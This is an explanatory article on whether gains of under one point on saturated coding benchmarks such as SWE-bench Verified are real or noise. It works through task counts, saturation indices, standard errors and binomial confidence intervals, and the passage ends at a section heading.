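# Whether a gain of under one point on a saturated coding benchmark is signal or noise, and how to tell

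## What a coding benchmark score is, and how many tasks a gain of under one point represents

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that developers and outside testers use to compare AI systems. A system attempts every task, a program marks each attempt as solved or not solved, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved. AI companies quote these scores when they release new models, and the differences between the top systems have become very small. On SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known benchmarks, the two leading systems in a public table of September 2026 scored 97.0% and 96.4%. Such a gap may be signal, meaning that one system really is better at something, or noise, meaning that the gap arose by chance and might have favored the other system. Telling which it is requires knowing what the systems did to get those scores.

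### How a task is built and graded

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Users file an "issue" to report a bug or request a feature, and a programmer may respond with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the projects had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

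For each task, the system receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and it has to edit the code without seeing the tests that will grade the edit. Some of those tests failed before the human programmer's fix and passed after it, so they show whether the bug is gone. Others passed both before and after the fix, so they show whether the edit has broken something else. The median task in the original benchmark has 51 tests of this second kind. The system solves the task only if every test passes, and there is no partial credit.

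OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from sympy, a Python library for algebra. A function called kernS crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code referred to a variable before giving it a value. The issue shows the crash in a few lines. The grading test passes kernS the same input and checks that it returns the right expression.

That announcement introduced the 500-task version. OpenAI had asked 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers on each task. It dropped about two thirds of them because at least one reviewer saw a serious fault, such as a vague description or a test that would reject a correct fix. It then kept as many of the harder remaining tasks as it could and chose the rest of the 500 at random. The screening missed some faults, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding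 capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and leaked solutions as the reasons the company stopped reporting the score.

The 500 tasks cover a narrow kind of work, mostly bug fixes. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django, and that, by the reviewers' estimates, about 90% of the 500 would each take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

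### Runs, pass@1 and harnesses

A run is one attempt by a system at every task in the benchmark. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same system can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes three example tasks that its model had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 probability of passing in a single attempt.

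Because of this randomness, a score has to state how many attempts the system had. The usual notation is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, averaged over tasks. Chen and colleagues estimate it by making n attempts at each task, where n is at least k, and counting the c that pass:

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn from the n, all fail. For k = 1 the expression reduces to c/n, the share of attempts that passed. A task that a system solves in three runs out of five therefore counts as 0.6 of a solved task in its pass@1, and with a single run every task counts as 0 or 1. The score depends heavily on k. The model that Chen and colleagues tested solved 28.8% of the tasks with one attempt per task and 70.2% with a hundred. The SWE-bench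 Verified scores discussed below are all pass@1.

A model alone can only produce text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it the task and tools for reading and editing files, then collects its answer. A benchmark score measures the model and harness together, and a good harness can raise it a lot. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on a 300-task version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the harness.

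### Converting points into tasks

Benchmarks vary widely in their number of tasks. HumanEval has 164, which Chen and colleagues wrote by hand. Each asks for one short Python function, and an average of 7.7 tests check it. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder successor to SWE-bench in the same format, with 731 public tasks and 1,134 private ones. Its reference solutions average 107 lines of code across four files. Terminal-Bench tests work at a computer's command line, such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a server. Its second version, released in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025), has 89 tasks, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).

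A point is one percentage point of score, so each task on a benchmark of N tasks is worth 100/N points. The table applies this to a single run.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Points per task | Most tasks in a gain of under one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 1.12 | 0 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.61 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 0.20 | 4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public set | 731 | 0.14 | 7 |
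| SWE-bench, original | 2,294 | 0.04 | 22 |

On HumanEval, a gain of under one point represents one more Python function solved. On SWE-bench Verified it represents at most four tasks, since five make exactly one point. On Terminal-Bench a single run cannot produce such a gain. On SWE-Bench Pro it can be as many as seven tasks. Deng and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 43.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 42.7%. If each figure comes from one run, the only whole numbers of tasks that fit are 319 and 312, a difference of seven.

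Averaging over several runs lets the score change in smaller steps. Five runs of 500 tasks are 2,500 attempts, each worth 0.04 points, so a gap of 0.6 points is a net difference of 15 successful attempts. The same gap could come from three tasks that one system solves in all five runs and the other in none, or from fifteen tasks that one system solves in one more run than the other.

Scores are not always based on the advertised number of tasks, either. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research organisation Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines and scores the other 484. The page also reports that GPT-5's published score was based on 477 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 489. On any of these counts, a gain of under one point is still at most four tasks. But leaving out 16 tasks could in the worst case shift a score by 3.2 points, several times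 the gain in question. Epoch AI expects a far smaller effect, and found a shift of 0.1 points for GPT-5 Mini.

A gain of under one point is an absolute difference between two scores, which at low scores is very different from a relative gain of under one percent. A system that rises from 20.0% to 20.8% on SWE-bench Verified has gained 0.8 points, or four tasks, but has improved its score by 4%. Near the top of the scale, the two measures are almost equal. Going from 96.4% to 97.0% is a gain of 0.6 points and a relative gain of 0.62%. The same gain looks larger when reported as a reduction in failures, which fall by 17%, from 18 to 15.

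### The pair 97.0% and 96.4%

Those two scores come from the *SWE-bench Verified* table, dated 1 September 2026, from Vals AI, a company that tests language models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came first with 97.0%, or 485 of 500 tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, came second with 96.4%, or 482 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol came third with 96.2%, or 481 tasks.

Both leaders ran in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only the command line as a tool. SWE-bench's own website also uses this harness for its default ranking. Vals AI kept each provider's default settings except for the output limit, which it set to the maximum. It does not state the number of runs, but it probably ran each system once. All 88 scores in the table are multiples of 0.2, as single runs of 500 tasks would give, and averaging several runs would almost certainly have produced some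 scores between those steps.

The two systems' totals differ by only three tasks, but they got different results on at least eleven. Vals AI also splits the results by how long a human engineer would need. In the one-to-four-hour band, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all 42 tasks and Opus 5 solved 90%, which must mean 38. So DeepSeek V4 Pro solved at least four tasks that Opus 5 missed. To finish three ahead overall, Opus 5 must have solved at least seven that DeepSeek V4 Pro missed.

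In the same table, Opus 5 cost $1.29 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.10, so a buyer who chose on the score alone would pay about thirteen times as much to solve three more tasks in 500. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with the model in July, puts Opus 5 at 96.0%, averaged over five runs. That is one point below the Vals AI figure and also below DeepSeek V4 Pro's score.

Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the top systems score too close to the ceiling for it to tell them apart, and no longer runs it on new models. Anthropic still reported a score for Opus 5, but left the benchmark out of the summary table in its system card, where the coding results start with SWE-Bench Pro.

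### Standard errors, intervals and p-values

The statistical terms for such gaps are easiest to explain with a coin. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times, gets 58 heads, and wants to know whether the coin is biased.

The share of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin varies around 50% from one set of tosses to the next. The typical distance from the true value is the standard error. For a share p measured on n tosses, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 tosses of a fair coin. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tosses.

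A confidence interval uses the standard error to give a range for the true share of heads. With 58 heads, the estimated standard error is 4.9 points, and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 48% to 68%. About 95% of intervals built this way from many sets of tosses would contain the true share, but that is not the probability that this particular interval does.

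The null hypothesis is the default explanation being tested, here that the coin is fair. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. For the coin, that is the probability of getting 58 or more heads, or 42 or fewer, which is about 0.13. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so 58 heads would not qualify.

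A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it can't measure how likely that hypothesis is. A p-value of 0.13 therefore does not mean that there is a 13% chance that the coin is fair, though people often read it that way. Suppose the coin came from a bag of 1,000, of which 999 are fair and one lands heads 58% of the time. After 58 heads the p-value is still 0.13, but the chance that the coin is fair is above 99.5%, because nearly all the coins in the bag are fair.

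A high p-value does not show that the coin is fair, either. If a coin lands heads 55% of the time, a test of 100 tosses would miss the bias more than four times out of five. A small bias can also produce a low p-value if there are enough tosses. A million tosses with 50.5% heads would give a p-value very close to zero, although the bias is only half a point.

Benchmark scores are also shares, and some publications report them with standard errors. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which presents a large collection of coding tasks in many programming languages, lists the model DeepSeek-V3.2 at 12.22% on 60 Go tasks, with a standard error of 3.88 points and a 95% interval from 4.62% to 19.82%. The Vals AI table gives scores without standard errors. For the top two systems in that table, the null hypothesis would be that their true scores are the same and that the three-task difference between them is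 due to chance.

### The questions inside "signal or noise"

"Luck" and "true score" can each mean more than one thing here. Opus 5's lead could come from chance variation that would change the result if Vals AI ran both systems again on the same 500 tasks. It could also depend on which 500 GitHub issues were chosen, or on differences in test conditions, such as time limits and machines. Even if none of these explains the lead, it could reflect something the tests happen to reward other than better coding.

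Opus 5 might beat DeepSeek V4 Pro in every rerun because three of these issues suit it, and then lose on a fresh set. A lead could also hold up on every rerun and every fresh set drawn from the same projects for reasons other than coding ability, such as one provider's servers timing out less often or one model having read more of the projects' later code in training. Standard errors and p-values account for variation between reruns and in the choice of tasks, but they cannot show whether server timeouts or memorised answers caused the lead.

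## How saturation compresses the differences between systems

In the Vals AI table of September 2026, seven systems scored between 95.0% and 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 5 led that group, 0.6 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Scores bunch up like this partly because the systems have become more alike, and partly because the same advantage in ability produces a much smaller gap in score near the top of the scale than in the middle.

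### Saturation, stagnation and human-level performance

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores do not reliably separate the top systems and the best score is close to the benchmark's ceiling, the highest score that any system could reach. The ceiling may be below 100%, for example if some tasks have faulty tests. Since nobody knows the ceiling in advance, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues infer it from the scores seen so far.

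In slides on *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) call a benchmark stagnated if the top systems score alike but are still far from the ceiling. A better method may then separate the systems again. They give the first version of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation that can end with a breakthrough.

SWE-bench Verified seems to have gone through a similar phase. In the Vals AI table, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all score between 77.4% and 78.8%, a spread of 1.4 points. Later models passed the 79% ceiling that those five scores alone could have suggested: Claude Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, Opus 4.8 reached 88.6% and Opus 5 reached 97.0%.

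Other researchers define saturation as reaching human-level performance. Akhtar and colleagues avoid this definition because human scores are often missing or inconsistently measured, and because a benchmark can remain useful after systems pass the human score. If engineers solved 80% of the tasks in a large benchmark and three systems solved 85%, 90% and 95%, the benchmark would still rank the three easily. Saturation also doesn't begin at a particular score. As *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) points out, it depends on which models are compared, under what protocol and with how much uncertainty.

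### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the spread among the top five systems' scores with the noise in those scores. The calculation below uses the top five scores in the Vals AI table, which are 97.0%, 96.4%, 96.2%, 95.6% and 95.4%.

1. Subtract the fifth score from the first. The spread is 1.6 points.
2. Estimate the standard error of that difference as √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)]/m), where s₁ and s₅ are the two scores written as fractions. The obvious choice for m is the number of tasks, n, but the default is √n. For 500 tasks m is therefore about 22, and the standard error is 5.7 points.
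3. Divide the spread by the standard error to get the normalized range, R. Here R is 0.28.
4. Calculate the index as exp(−R²), which gives 0.92.

The index is 1 when the first and fifth systems tie, and it falls towards 0 as the spread grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.7 to 0.9 high saturation and values of 0.9 or more very high saturation. SWE-bench Verified is in the very high range.

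They applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them from the technical reports of large AI developers. Of the 60, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that its maintainers keep adding to, scored 0.77, so adding new problems had not kept the top systems' scores apart.

Using √n instead of n for the number of tasks has a large effect on these results. Akhtar and colleagues did this to stop a benchmark's size from dominating the index, but it treats 500 tasks as if they were 22, which makes the noise look 4.7 times as large as it would under the usual formula. The table repeats the calculation with the full number of tasks for the five benchmarks they work through and for SWE-bench Verified.

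| Benchmark | Tasks | Top-five spread, in points | Index with √n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.6 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

All six benchmarks move to a lower category. LiveCodeBench drops from high saturation to very low, which is justified because its first and fifth systems are 2.9 ordinary standard errors apart, well above the usual threshold of 1.96. The index can therefore rank benchmarks by how crowded they are at the top, but it is not a significance test, and the count of 29 does not mean that 29 benchmarks fail to separate their leaders. The category names also don't fit the last column. SWE-bench Verified would count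 as having low saturation there, although its first and fifth systems are only 1.3 ordinary standard errors apart, too close for a conventional test to separate.

The index also leaves out half of the definition. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so in effect it measures only how close the top systems are to each other. LiveBench, a mixed set of regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99 with top scores of about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues interpret as stagnation. The five models that scored around 78% on SWE-bench Verified would also get 0.99, a higher index than the current top five get, even though nearly 20 points of progress were still to come.

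Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, found the same ambiguity when comparing kinds of work. Mathematics benchmarks with a high index all had near-perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, yet nearly all of those also had a high index. Majumdar suggests that writing has a real ceiling, because what counts as good depends partly on the reader. That may be right, but a cluster of scores is weak evidence for it, since the cluster at 78% on SWE-bench Verified would have looked the same.

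Akhtar and colleagues also found that saturation was most consistently associated with a benchmark's age and size, with older benchmarks and those with fewer tasks more saturated. The effect of size follows partly from the formula, in which fewer tasks mean more noise and a higher index. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but very few of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

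Researchers rarely check whether the gaps they report exceed the noise. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to Ulurmak and Kurban.

### Why the gap shrinks faster than the noise

A percentage is an awkward scale for ability because it stops at 100. Statisticians often use the log-odds instead, which have no upper limit. The odds of solving a task are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% chance of success has log-odds of 0, and a 97% chance has log-odds of 3.48.

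The simplest model built on this scale is the Rasch model. It gives each system an ability θ and each task a difficulty z, and sets the chance that the system solves the task at

p = σ(θ − z), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The log-odds of success are then θ − z. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports how well the model fits 67,000 results from 134 systems on the 500 tasks. The lab held back a fifth of the results when it fitted the model. Given one success and one failure from that fifth, the model gave the success the higher probability about 94% of the time. One number per system and one per task therefore describe the results well, although they cannot capture a system's particular strengths.

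Suppose for now that all tasks are equally hard, so that p is also the expected score. If one system has slightly more ability than another, by an amount δ on the log-odds scale, the gap in their scores is approximately δ times the slope of the curve, and the slope is p(1 − p):

gap ≈ δ × p(1 − p)

This slope is 0.25 at a score of 50% but only 0.029 at 97%. The noise shrinks too. If each system attempts n tasks, and the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the gap is

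standard error ≈ √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Because of the square root, the noise shrinks more slowly than the gap. Dividing one by the other gives the ratio of signal to noise:

gap / standard error ≈ δ × √(n × p(1 − p)/2)

The log-odds are 3.48 for Opus 5 and 3.29 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so δ is 0.19. The next table shows how the same difference in ability would appear at other scores on a 500-task benchmark.

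| Score | Gap, in points | Standard error, in points | Gap divided by standard error | Tasks needed, relative to a 50% score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.7 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 97% | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 25 |

The gap at 97% is slightly below the real 0.6 points because the curve is a little steeper at DeepSeek V4 Pro's score. On a benchmark where both systems solved about half the tasks, the same difference in ability would have produced a gap of 4.7 points. Detecting that difference takes about 8.6 times as many tasks at 97% as at 50%, so 500 tasks at 97% are about as useful for this purpose as 58 tasks at 50%. Even at 50%, the gap would be only 1.5 standard errors, below the 1.96 threshold, so saturation is not the only difficulty.

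The compression is visible in the Vals AI results for tasks of different difficulty. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 90% of the tasks that would take an engineer under 15 minutes, and Opus 4.8 solved 93%. On tasks of one to four hours, they solved 64% and 74%. The newer model's advantage in points was more than three times as large on the long tasks, but its advantage in log-odds was nearly the same, at 0.4 on the short tasks and 0.5 on the long ones. There are only 42 long tasks, so their figures are rough, but the pattern matches the formula's prediction.

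### Tasks that every system solves

The tasks also vary widely in difficulty. In those results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 83% of the tasks in the shortest band and 31% of those in the one-to-four-hour band. Unequal difficulty makes the compression worse, because the average of p(1 − p) over the individual tasks then determines the gap, and this average is always lower than p(1 − p) calculated from the overall score.

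As an extreme case, suppose two systems are certain to solve 450 tasks and each has about a 70% chance of solving each of the remaining 50. Both score around 97%, but any difference between their scores comes from the 50 hard tasks. An ability difference of 0.19 then produces a gap of 0.4 points, compared with 0.5 when all tasks are equally hard. A real gap of 0.6 points would therefore imply an ability difference larger than 0.19.

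Both systems are certain to solve the 450 easy tasks, so p(1 − p) is zero and each task adds the same amount to both scores, giving no information about which system is better. Removing these tasks would raise the gap from 0.4 points to 4, but the noise from the remaining 50 would also grow tenfold, so the comparison would be no more reliable. Terminal-Bench's developers removed saturated tasks from version 4.0. This makes the scores easier to read and the benchmark cheaper to run, but only new tasks of suitable difficulty can add evidence.

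Only 11 to 33 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified distinguish the top two systems. Opus 5 failed 15 tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro failed 18, so their results can differ on at most 33, and the difficulty bands show that they differ on at least 11.

The same problem arises for a system that solves every task it attempts. Its results show that it is better than the benchmark can measure, but not by how much. The Rasch model estimates its ability as infinite, and that of a system that fails every task as minus infinity. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Terminal-Bench* page, which lists that benchmark as saturated, reports that 22 of 192 systems had the same result on every task and so have no finite estimate.

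### Counting failures instead of successes

Gains of under one point arguably matter more near the ceiling than elsewhere. A system at 97% can gain at most three points, so any further progress looks small when measured in points. Halving Opus 5's failures would add only 1.5 points. People who rely on a coding system care about its failures because someone has to find and repair them. Opus 5 had 15 failures, 17% fewer than DeepSeek V4 Pro's 18. If those rates held in ordinary use, 10,000 bug fixes would leave 300 failures with Opus 5 and 360 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

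Small differences also compound when a job has many steps. A job that needs 20 fixes in a row succeeds 54% of the time if each fix has an independent 97% chance of success, but 48% of the time if each has a 96.4% chance. A benchmark difference of 0.6 points could therefore matter a lot to a company that runs such jobs all day.

This argument shows that a real reduction of 17% would be worth having. It does not show that there was one, and the evidence for that consists of 33 failures. The uncertainty is easiest to calculate for the logarithm of the ratio of the two failure rates. With x₁ and x₂ failures in n tasks each, its standard error is

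√(1/x₁ − 1/n + 1/x₂ − 1/n)

For 15 and 18 failures in 500 tasks, the logarithm of the failure ratio is −0.18, with a standard error of 0.34. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio from 0.42 to 1.63. The results are thus compatible with Opus 5 failing anywhere from 58% less often to 63% more often than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so counting failures enlarges the uncertainty as well as the gap. The formula treats the two sets of results as independent, although both systems attempted the same tasks. Accounting for the shared tasks would narrow the interval, but it would still include 1, the value for equal failure rates.

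### Vals AI's decision to stop

Vals AI archived SWE-bench Verified as saturated but does not state what threshold it used. Stanford AIMS Lab lists the benchmark as not saturated, but its listing covers a different set of systems, and saturation depends on which systems are compared.

The Vals AI results fit both parts of the definition by Akhtar and colleagues. By the ordinary standard error, which uses all 500 tasks, the systems in second to seventh place are all less than 1.96 standard errors behind Opus 5. Kimi K3, in eighth place with 93.4%, is the first system at least that far behind. The top seven still differ in cost, from $0.10 to $2.05 per task, and in average time, from 3 to 14 minutes. Akhtar and colleagues warn that systems with indistinguishable scores may also differ in other ways, such as robustness.

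Opus 5 also scores close to the ceiling. It missed 15 of the 500 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved at least four of those, so at least 489 tasks are solvable and the highest achievable score is at least 97.8%. To finish 1.96 standard errors ahead of Opus 5, a new system would need to score about 98.8%, which means solving nine more tasks than Opus 5 did.

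## Noise from the choice of tasks

The standard errors above assume that the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are a sample from a larger set of tasks, an assumption some people reject. If they are a sample, Claude Opus 5's three-task lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro could depend on which tasks were included. If the score describes only those 500 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no error.

### Fixed set or sample

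*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two things a score can measure. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the tasks in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential tasks similar to those.

The argument for benchmark accuracy is that every system attempts the same 500 tasks, and anyone who repeated the test would use them again. The choice of tasks therefore cannot change the result and needs no error term. On this view, Opus 5 has a better score than DeepSeek V4 Pro because it solved three more tasks, and the only uncertainty is variation between runs. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, considers the fixed set the right target for reporting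 results on a published benchmark and for comparing two models on the same problems.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark score as a measure of how skilled a system is. It supposes that the tasks were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population of possible tasks. Since systems differ in which tasks they can solve, another draw would have produced different scores and perhaps a different leader. On this view, 97.0% is an estimate of the share of the whole population that Opus 5 would solve.

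Both arguments are sound, but they answer different questions. Benchmark accuracy shows whether Opus 5 solves more of these 500 tasks, while generalized accuracy shows whether it would solve more of other tasks like them. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the work by Keller and colleagues, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

A developer checking whether an update has broken anything can reasonably treat the tasks as a fixed set. Someone choosing a coding system usually can't, because programmers fixed the bugs in SWE-bench Verified long ago, and the score is useful only as a guide to how the system will do on other work.

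### The objection that nobody drew the tasks at random

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) states the assumption behind the population view, that the test data come from a fixed but unknown distribution. Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench by picking 12 popular Python projects and keeping the pull requests that passed their filters, not by sampling from such a distribution. OpenAI chose some of the 500 tasks in the Verified version at random, but from a pool of fewer than 600 that had passed its screening. When a sample of n tasks takes up most of a pool of N, the standard error is multiplied by √(1 − n/N), which here is roughly a third. This random draw, the only one in the benchmark's history, therefore explains little of the noise that Miller has in mind.

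A standard error describes how much a score would change if someone drew another set of tasks by the same random process. It does not account for how bug fixes in popular Python projects differ from programming in general, and in practice nothing guarantees that a 95% interval will contain the true score 95% of the time.

But the objection does not make a small gap more convincing. If the tasks are unrepresentative, the results have an unknown bias in addition to the ordinary noise. A designer can reduce noise below that of a random draw by balancing the tasks, for instance by fixing the share from each level of difficulty, but OpenAI's preference for harder tasks was not that kind of balancing. For most purposes, the random-sampling formula gives a reasonable first estimate of how much scores would vary with another set of similar tasks, and it is the only estimate available from a single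 published score.

### The standard error of a score

Suppose a system would solve a share p of the population. Record each task as X = 1 if the system solves it and X = 0 if it fails. The mean of X is p. Because 0 and 1 are their own squares, the mean of X² is also p, so the variance of one result is

mean of X² − (mean of X)² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

If the tasks are independent, their variances add, and the number solved out of n has variance np(1 − p). The score is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². Taking the square root gives

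standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The derivation holds even if some tasks are harder than others, because the system still solves a randomly drawn task with overall probability p.

For Opus 5, with p = 0.97 and n = 500, the standard error is 0.76 points, or almost four tasks. For DeepSeek V4 Pro it is 0.83 points. Miller combines two standard errors by adding their squares, as if the two systems had attempted separate sets of tasks:

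standard error of the difference = √(0.76² + 0.83²) = 1.13 points

Dividing the 0.6-point gap by its standard error of 1.13 gives a z-score of about 0.5, far below the usual threshold of 1.96. The p-value is about 0.60, so two equally good systems would show a gap at least this large more often than not. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.6 to +2.8 points. Both systems attempted the same tasks, so a paired comparison would narrow the interval.

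Charts can make such gaps look more certain than they are. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that AI companies often draw error bars that extend only one standard error on each side. Such a bar contains the true value about 68% of the time, but readers tend to assume it almost certainly does. The bars for Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro would still overlap. With standard errors of this size, they would stop overlapping at a gap of 1.6 points, although a conventional significance test would require 2.2.

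### How far apart the two views are in numbers

Ye gives an extreme case in which a system always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. On 500 such tasks it scores 50% in every run, so its benchmark accuracy has no uncertainty. The formula above still gives a standard error of 2.2 points, which is correct for generalized accuracy because another 500 tasks might include 240 or 260 that the system can solve.

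Real benchmarks are between this case and one where every task is a coin toss. Miller splits the variance of a single result into two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of xᵢ between tasks + average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the system's chance of solving task i. The first term is task-sampling noise, and the second is run-to-run noise. A standard error computed from one run per task includes both, so it overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, which comes only from run-to-run noise.

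Counting repeated runs as extra tasks understates the noise from the choice of tasks. Five runs of 500 tasks give 2,500 results, and putting n = 2,500 into the formula would cut Opus 5's standard error from 0.76 to 0.34 points. But the benchmark still has only 500 tasks, and five attempts at one task are not five independent draws from the population of tasks. Ye reports that Zhou and colleagues measured this kind of pooling in code evaluation and found that the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set of problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones.

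Keller and colleagues recommend mixed models, which are related to the Rasch model and treat task difficulties as draws from a distribution. On results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about how difficulty varies, and computing them requires the result for every task, which a table of final scores does not include.

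### Why the symmetric interval fails near 100%

For Opus 5, the usual symmetric 95% interval runs from 95.5% to 98.5%. It is based on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a symmetric bell curve. The approximation is poor near 100%, where a score has more room to fall than to rise.

The interval formula fails most clearly when a model gets a perfect score. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all 42 tasks in the one-to-four-hour band, so p(1 − p) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 42 successes don't prove that the model would never fail. With one to three failures, the interval extends above 100%. On a 500-task benchmark, this happens at scores from 99.4% to 99.8%.

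The problem is harder to see at 97%. The formula calculates the standard error from the observed score, so a lucky system gets a score that is too high and an interval that is too narrow. For example, a system with a true score of 97.0% should fail about 15 of 500 tasks. If it fails only 9, it scores 98.2%, and its interval starts just above the true score. If it fails 21, its interval is wider and includes the true score. The interval is therefore more often too high than too low. By the binomial distribution, it lies entirely above the true score 6.7% of the time and entirely below it 1.0% of the time.

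*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that a larger sample does not steadily improve the 95% interval's coverage, which is the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true value. For an event with a true rate of 0.5%, such as failure by a system that solves 99.5% of tasks, coverage rises to 94.5% at 591 trials and drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because, with 592 tasks, the interval for a system that fails exactly once no longer reaches the true failure rate.

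Textbooks often allow the symmetric interval when the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues found that, even for very large samples, coverage can fall to 87.5% under the first rule and 92.6% under the second. Opus 5, with about 15 expected failures, meets both rules.

### Wilson and Bayesian intervals

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids most of these faults by calculating the standard error from each candidate true score instead of the observed one. It contains every value p that satisfies

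(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² × p(1 − p)/n

where p̂ is the observed score and z is 1.96. Solving this quadratic gives the two ends:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For a score of 485 out of 500 tasks (97.0%), the interval is 95.1% to 98.2%. It extends 1.9 points below the score and 1.2 points above it, and it cannot go above 100%. The interval for DeepSeek V4 Pro is 94.4% to 97.7%, so each system's score lies inside the other's interval. For 42 successes in 42 tasks, the interval is 91.6% to 100%, which is much more believable than an interval containing only 100%.

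A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which true scores are plausible before the test. If every score from 0% to 100% is equally plausible, then after s successes in n tasks the updated distribution is

Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s)

This calculation, known as the beta-binomial model, uses the Beta family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. For Opus 5 it gives Beta(486, 16), whose middle 95% runs from 95.1% to 98.2%. This matches the Wilson interval to one decimal place.

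Unlike a confidence interval such as Wilson's, however, the Bayesian interval has a 95% probability of containing this particular true score, if one accepts the prior. The Bayesian method can also give the probability that one system is better than another. If the two sets of results are independent, Opus 5 has about a 70% chance of having the higher true score. Someone choosing between them at the same price should prefer Opus 5, but would have about a 30% chance of choosing the worse system on this measure.

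Neither method changes the conclusion about the gap. The statistician Robert Newcombe's method, which combines two Wilson intervals, gives a range of −1.7 to +2.9 points for the difference, close to the −1.6 to +2.8 from the ordinary formula.

### How many tasks the ordinary interval needs

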